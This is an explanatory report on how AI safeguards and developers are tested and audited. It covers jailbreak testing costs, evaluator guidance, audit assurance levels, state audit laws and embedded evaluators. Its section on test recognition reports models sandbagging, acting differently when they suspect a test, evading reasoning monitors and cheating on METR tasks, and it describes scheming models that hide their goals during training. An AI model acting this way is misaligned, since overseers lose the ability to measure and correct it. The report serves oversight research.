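The 1% bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Attackers look for other kinds of requests and reuse whatever works. Testers call an attack that works across many harmful requests a universal jailbreak. A system could refuse more than 99% of ordinary harmful requests and still comply with nearly all harmful requests from someone who has a universal jailbreak.

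For this reason, testers also report how much expert effort it took to get past the safeguards. AISI compared two leading systems' safeguards against biological misuse. The systems were released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the newer system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

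*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports how much it costs to find an attack that gets past a model's refusals. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI lists their cost as more than $14,200.

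That last figure is a minimum, because nobody knows what a successful search would have cost. By the arithmetic of clean tests, no successes in 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would work, but this gives no bound for techniques outside FAR.AI's collection. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the results, and cautions that meeting it does not make a model secure.

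The time and money needed to find a jailbreak depend on the skill and access of the tester, who may also get lucky in a single search. These figures also apply only to the first person who finds it. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it at almost no expense or effort until the company fixes the fault.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability score matters most and limits how far the others can move the final rating. It is measured against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak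 of one company's model could get a lower rating because a rival's safeguards are weak. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Published test results

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, AISI says it has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. It later tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

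| Tester and system | Access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, the safety monitors' reasoning, and no account bans | May to August, with roughly weekly meetings | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, after which OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Early access, then the released product | Collaboration in July; total hours not stated | Two new security flaws and an attack that worked about half the time; OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
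| AISI: GPT-5.5 (2026) | Safeguards for public use, and harmful cyber requests that OpenAI supplied | Six hours to develop a jailbreak | The jailbreak worked on every request supplied; AISI could not verify the final fix |
| FAR.AI: four models (2026) | The same conditions for each model | 1,500 attacks per model | Hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two |

The CAISI result concerns a different danger from the others, because the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The test therefore examined the product's security, not whether it refused harmful requests.

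Most of the detail about the two 2025 tests comes from OpenAI, the company being tested. The agencies supported the basic account but referred readers to the companies for specifics. AISI welcomed the companies' posts about the work, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the posts described "concrete security improvements".

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is strong evidence that the version it tested had a serious weakness, but much weaker evidence about the version the public later received. OpenAI also chose the requests and might have left out the subjects on which its safeguards were worst, so passing the test would have shown less than failing it did. AISI has found that even within one category of misuse, some models answer certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

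FAR.AI's failure to find jailbreaks in two models is consistent with AISI's record, because FAR.AI used known techniques, while AISI's experts also invent new ones, sometimes with inside knowledge of the safeguards. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's results, protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Brief tests would therefore tend to overrate these protections.

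Some companies also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. AISI mentions these programmes as a way to spot attacks that are spreading online, but gives no results from them. To interpret a bounty result, readers need to know how many skilled people took part, for how long and for what reward. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the reward was too small to attract skilled people.

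### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which asks outside evaluators of models like its own to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist attack, or how models compare under equal conditions. Each claim needs a different set-up. A comparison requires the same tools and budget for every model, whereas a safeguard test should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount.

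The budget can greatly change the result. In one AISI test of hacking ability, letting a model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

Evaluators should also look for faults that distort scores. For example, the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may exploit a flaw in the scoring. The research non-profit METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut this to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes it had gained by cheating. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is on a test of ability.

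This is good advice, and some of it goes against OpenAI's interests. A company that wanted easy tests would not ask for the strongest credible attack, or use a jailbreak of its own product as an example. But OpenAI also had good reason to publish the advice, since it would prefer evaluators not to exaggerate the dangers of its models. It warns that giving testers too large a budget could overstate a problem. That may be true, but someone has to decide which adversary is realistic, and a company that expects only amateurs will get a much easier test than one that expects a well-funded group. It would be better for the evaluator to decide this, or at least to publish results for several budgets.

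OpenAI also asks those who test its models' abilities to include a run with Codex, its own coding product. This is sensible if customers will use Codex, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the method. The list of what evaluators should disclose is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI said in 2025 that its contracts require testers to get its approval before they publish.

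The largest omission in OpenAI's guidance is a commitment to give evaluators enough time. The guidance tells them to report how much time and computing they used, but does not commit the company to providing enough of either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment.

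### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The model may then behave differently, for instance by refusing a request that it would grant to a real user. It might also deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by indicating to the model that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of these cases and 0% of the comparison cases. As OpenAI acknowledges, this makes the good behaviour harder to interpret, since the model may have answered honestly only because it suspected a test.

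The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers who count visible signs of awareness may therefore undercount it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so, and expects future versions to do so every time unless OpenAI changes course. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has also warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that don't believe anyone is watching.

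Some of the evidence is reassuring. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks for very long-term goals. But a model without such goals can still be more careful in a test, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of requests call for caution.

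If the model recognised half the requests in the 300-trial test as tests and always refused those, only the other 150 would provide evidence about how it treats real users, and the upper bound would double to about 2%. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

When a model may recognise that it is being tested, a failure is more reliable evidence than a clean result. If the model gives usable instructions for a weapon, they are dangerous whether or not it recognised the test. Simulated actions are harder to judge, because a model that recognises a simulation might attack a computer it would leave alone in reality. Test recognition is also less of a problem for account limits and filters that only classify text than for refusals that depend on the model's own training.

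Testers can reduce the uncertainty by making test requests look like real ones and checking whether refusals change when they add or remove signs of a test. They can also compare the results with a sample of real conversations, but only the company has those, so outsiders need its permission to see them.

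## What can an auditor establish?

An auditor can examine an organisation's records and software, and question its staff, in ways the public cannot. This access can firmly settle a narrow question, such as whether a person looked at every case before the organisation acted on it. Whether the answer reveals anything about harm depends mostly on what the auditor and the organisation agree before the work starts.

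The word "audit" covers very different arrangements. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues distinguish first-party audits, in which a company checks its own products, from second-party audits, in which a customer checks a supplier, and third-party audits, in which an ostensibly independent body does the checking. Because a consultant chosen and paid by the company may still count as a third party, they examine five features of an audit system rather than relying on these labels: how it selects targets and sets the scope, how independent the auditors are, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards bind them, and what has to happen after they report. In their survey of fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, every audit system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products have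 often struggled to get such access.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to recommend which payments to stop. The agency says caseworkers review every recommendation and correct the mistakes, and it hires an auditor to check that claim.

The auditor and the agency first agree on which claim, software version, offices and months the audit will cover. To audit "the review procedure", the auditor will mostly read documents, but to audit "whether review prevents wrongful stoppages", the auditor will have to test the caseworkers. The agency could leave out its busiest office, where reviewers have the least time, and still receive an accurate report on the others.

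The auditor also needs criteria that an agency could fail, such as "Caseworkers reject at least 80% of wrongful recommendations and no more than 10% of correct ones." Almost any agency can meet a vague criterion like "Caseworkers have authority to override the system." Raji and colleagues warn that vague criteria turn audits into a formality, and cite corporate ratings for environmental and social responsibility, where it is often unclear what the auditor has checked. Precise criteria can still leave gaps. New York City's law on hiring tools specifies what a bias audit must contain, but an auditor who follows such a list may never look at anything outside it.

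The auditor then gathers evidence from manuals, training records, system logs and interviews. If the logs show that caseworkers typically close a 40-page file after 20 seconds, they can't be reading it. But an agency that picks the files and the interviewees can make its oversight look better than it is. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a list of all cases, and compare that list with payment records to check that none are missing.

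An audit most easily slips into certifying paperwork during testing. If the auditor draws 60 closed cases at random and finds a caseworker's signature on every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all cases lack a signature. But a caseworker who signs everything unread would produce the same result. If the auditor plants 60 errors among a larger number of correct recommendations and the caseworkers catch 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch is about 38% to 62%, which shows that they miss a large share of errors. A careless reader may still take the signature check for the better evidence because its estimate is much more precise.

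An audit of a refusal mechanism can go wrong in the same way. The auditor reads the company's policy on misuse, confirms that engineers have installed a filter and reviews the company's own test results, but never sends the system a harmful request.

The auditor's conclusion should match the work behind it. Auditors in other industries distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they typically report only that they saw nothing to suggest a problem. Reasonable assurance requires enough work to state positively that the organisation met the criteria. Readers easily confuse the two. The report should also state how confident the auditor is and list what nobody tested.

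Follow-up matters because the audited organisation may ignore the findings or use them as advertising. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil liberties group's test method. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had collected its photographs. The benefits agency would follow up by fixing the causes of missed errors, then having the auditor repeat the test with new errors. If the agency only rewrote its manual, the auditor could close the finding without learning whether caseworkers had improved.

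### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes deeper audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover risks including deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

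They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding that is right about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a well-controlled public chatbot and miss an internal research model with fewer restrictions. Engineers might relax a filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm once a developer builds it into an agent that chains many tools. The public product may also be secure while the model's weights are poorly guarded against theft.

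Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level adds access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Ability to send requests to several versions of the system, with filters on or off; some confidential documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks |
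| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Part of the system's inner workings; ability to remove every safeguard; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
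| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the people who designed the checks | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor testing refusal mechanisms can find glaring failures but has to assume that the version it tested is the one the public uses. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that assumption and can also discover that the company published only its favourable results. Neither level would reliably uncover a determined fraud, such as a hidden system with its safeguards removed.

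Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

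A high assurance level means that the auditor is very sure of the conclusion, not that the safeguards are good. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertised "an AAL-3 audit" without the findings would tell customers very little about how good its safeguards are.

The levels also protect better against deception than against an honest choice of the wrong test. The example conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditor got the same results as the company. If the company had chosen a bad test, as the Polish ministry did, the auditor would only repeat the mistake. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by arguing that auditors should be free to define their own measures. That freedom seems at least as important as access, because an auditor with complete access to the wrong test still learns nothing about the right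 one.

Some of their proposals would improve audits at any level. Auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. They should also state which model version, safety settings and route of access each finding applies to, and the finding should expire when any of these changes materially. Auditors might review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes in the system's behavior.

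The paper is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that audits at the higher levels find more faults. Several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate or test AI systems and would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources about whether audits change what companies do, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

### Who chooses and pays

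The main threat to an auditor's independence is that the audited party usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI auditor may fear losing access, which it needs to do the work.

Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Few companies build frontier models, so a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below such a limit. Auditors could disclose their financial ties, wait before taking a job with a client or auditing a former employer, and refuse to sell consulting to companies they audit. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

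The best evidence on whether this would help comes from factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report.

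The written rules were strict. Auditors had to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At most plants, measuring the pollution properly would have cost more than these fees, which suggests that auditors often didn't measure it properly.

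The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly selected half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of such a recheck.
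- In the second year, auditors earned more if the rechecks showed that their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies rechecked a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system having more honest auditors.

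Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants could no longer count on a favorable report. Few studies of auditing measure whether a reform reduced the harm it was meant to reduce.

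The regulator later adopted much of the experiment permanently. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, reports that from January 2015 the state assigned auditors at random, fixed their fees in advance and had academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped apart from the other changes. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

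### What carries over from Gujarat to AI

Auditors of AI systems face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties for bad auditors, but more than a quarter of its audits still falsely reported compliance. Similar rules for AI auditors may therefore do little unless someone checks their work.

AI audits are also harder to recheck. The Gujarat agency could return to the same sampling point and compare two readings in the same units against a legal limit. No law limits how many errors a caseworker may miss, so two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same office. Attacks on refusal mechanisms depend on skill, so a second team that breaks a system the first team found secure may just be better at finding jailbreaks. The company might also have changed its filters between the visits. To make rechecks fair,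 the company would have to save the version that the auditor tested, and the auditor would have to record its test cases and how it graded the results.

Rechecks deter less when there are fewer audits. If an auditor files k false reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one gets rechecked is:

1 − 0.8^k

An auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, while a specialist who audits only two AI companies and falsifies both reports has a 36% chance. An inspecting body would have to recheck about two in every three reports to raise the specialist's chance to 89%.

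Random assignment also works best with many clients and interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed broadly similar measurements. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and an auditor who is expert in biological weapons may know little about stolen passwords. Regulators could instead assign teams that have all the necessary skills, or choose at random from a short list of qualified teams. Random assignment would be easier for hiring and credit tools, which many employers and lenders use in similar ways.

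Paying auditors from a central fund should be the easiest part to copy, since it needs no agreement on how to measure safety. But honest reports alone may not make AI companies improve. The factories cut their pollution because they expected a regulator to act on what it learned.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the EU market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the Article 14 requirement that people can oversee it effectively. For most high-risk uses, the provider does the whole check itself.

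| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for education, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
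| Biometric systems where such standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | An outside body |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often an outside body for riskier products |

The outside body is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments. It reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory, and in some circumstances get access to the trained model. These powers allow a much better check than reading documentation alone, but the provider can normally choose its notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

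A provider that assesses itself carries out a first-party audit. It confirms that its quality management meets the Act, examines its own documentation and checks that the system's design matches that documentation. The provider may still be careful, since it must sign a declaration that the system complies and can face penalties if the system doesn't. But a hiring tool can carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, without an outsider having tested it.

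A notified body examines the provider's design, usually before an employer or a bank starts using the system. It can test whether the screen gives overseers the information they need, or try out the stop button with volunteers. It can't know how many errors a particular bank's staff will miss when they are busy. Article 26 makes the bank responsible for assigning competent people, but Article 43 doesn't require anyone to check that it has. The system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially changed, but not if the bank changes its staff.

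The refusal mechanism of a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside Article 43 altogether, because the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

### The American audit laws of 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting duties for such companies, and Illinois added an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three states' laws are otherwise nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as a de facto national standard.

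Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied".

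The company hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the company can insist that the auditor read them on company premises without taking notes. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or test a model, but an auditor could argue that it can't do the job without interviews and tests.

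Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still withhold passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Evidence that a refusal mechanism fails could easily be withheld on one of these grounds.

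The Act doesn't require auditors to measure how well safeguards work. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess the safeguards' effectiveness, and the company must do what it promises there. How demanding the audit is therefore depends on what the company promised, and a company that promised little can comply easily. The section of the Act that auditors check compliance with also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company publicly claims that its chatbot reliably refuses to help build weapons, a conscientious auditor would have to ask whether this is true.

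California took a different approach with two laws that do not require any company to be audited. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 9 September. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The agency has until 2028 to publish the criteria for designation.

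The successive drafts on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page show that the bill's legal protection for developers weakened. An early draft would have given developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later one would have made courts presume that these developers had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive. The change is sensible because a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits would encourage it to look for the most lenient auditor.

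Other changes made the law weaker. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version that would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, but the final law has no commission. An earlier definition of a covered audit also included assessing whether a system met the minimum "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" needed to comply with state law. The final definition refers to the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for compliance. An auditor could meet that definition by confirming that an oversight procedure exists.

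AB 1405 uses this narrower definition too, according to the bill text on the news site CalMatters. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must join a public register. Auditors can't examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but under the final text they can apply as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

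The most useful part of AB 1405 may be its rules on what a report must contain. Auditors have to list anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. A reader could then see that an auditor had confirmed that an override exists but never tested the people who use it. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, so the public may never see this list.

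| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No | No, but other laws may require one |
| Who may audit? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | Auditors that the state has designated as experts | From 2029, registered auditors, with separate rules for accountants |
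| What do they examine? | Compliance with the Act's duties and the company's own framework | Risks of an AI system, using methods that the auditor proposes to the state | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law |
| Who sees the result? | The company; the public and state officials see a redacted version | The law doesn't require publication of individual results; auditors report their methods to the state each year | The client |
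| Must they test effectiveness? | Not expressly | No | No |

All three laws let the audited company pay its auditor, and none of their audit rules includes random assignment, payment from a common fund or routine rechecks. California will accept reports of auditor misconduct and can remove auditors from the register. But complaints only help if somebody notices a bad audit, and in Gujarat the false readings looked ordinary until an independent agency repeated the measurements.

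### When an audit is the right instrument

An auditor can test a specific claim, such as "our reviewers catch at least 80% of wrongful benefit stoppages" or "this filter runs on every route to the model". Claims that a system is "safe" or "under human control" are too vague to test. Someone other than the operator should set the pass mark, or at least approve it, before anyone sees the results.

The auditor also needs access that matches the claim. Documents are enough to establish that a company has a policy, but to establish that a safeguard works, the auditor must be able to test the version in use, choose its own cases and, for human oversight, watch the people who do the job. If the operator may be lying, even good contractual access may not be enough, because the operator can decide what to reveal. An AAL-2 audit assumes that the operator isn't lying. If a checker has good reason to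 doubt this, it needs the legal power to demand evidence.

Audits work best on systems and workplaces that change slowly enough for the findings to stay true until someone uses them. A company that updates its chatbot every week would need continuous monitoring, or an agreement that the findings lapse with each important update. It also helps if an audit can be repeated, because a second team that reruns a sample of the tests can catch a careless or dishonest auditor.

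Finally, someone must be able to act on a bad result. A bank might refuse to buy the system, an insurer might raise its premium, or a regulator might order changes. If only the audited company sees the report, honest managers can still use it to fix faults, but outsiders have no more reason to trust the system than before.

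## What can evaluators working inside AI companies establish?

Most outside evaluators receive an AI model shortly before its release, send it requests and study the answers. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR could use these to measure what the model could do. But for most questions about how OpenAI had trained the model, or what the model had done inside the company, METR would have had to rely on what OpenAI told it.

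Embedded evaluators try to answer such questions by working inside the company, where they can read training records and monitoring logs and talk to the staff who produced them. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced such a programme in autumn 2026.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators need to look beyond the finished model to detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities. According to Apollo, a scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it timed its misbehavior so that developers never saw any while they could still stop it, and if its reasoning was too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other situations.

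A model that meets both conditions at the end of training may not have met them earlier. It might have schemed clumsily, or reasoned about scheming in plain words, before further training removed the visible signs without removing the goal. Evaluators could look for this in three kinds of record:

- Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. Evaluators can test them like a finished model and see whether a tendency appears and then vanishes.
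- Training data includes the tasks the model practised on, its attempts and the rewards it received. A model may cheat in an artificial test, but evaluators need the training data to find out whether the developer repeatedly rewarded it for cheating.
- Intervention records describe what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

Intervention records matter because individually sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. For example, if engineers respond to alarming reasoning every time by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before.

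Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also plans to offer assessments during training, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them. But answering even simpler questions requires a company's internal records. Nobody can tell from a finished model whether the company kept its monitoring on or whether a manager ignored a warning.

Inspecting training also needn't delay a release, because evaluators can work while training continues. The main obstacle is secrecy. Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a company can keep them on its own computers and limit how much an evaluator takes away. Others, such as a new training method, may fit into two sentences, which an evaluator will remember after leaving. Companies usually protect these with confidentiality agreements.

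### The two programmes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in an essay in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Agreeing on terms was harder. CNA reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

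On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- Those in the highest tier have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the middle tier.

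METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, which rests only on an agreement rather than on legal powers like those of bank examiners.

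OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training.

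The blogger thezvi, who quotes the OpenAI announcements at length, and CNA give most of the terms below.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not stated |
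| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, intervention records, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training attempts, test results and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Internal workings of models, including during training |
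| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Not stated | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Not stated |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | As for METR, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
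| Payment | None | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |

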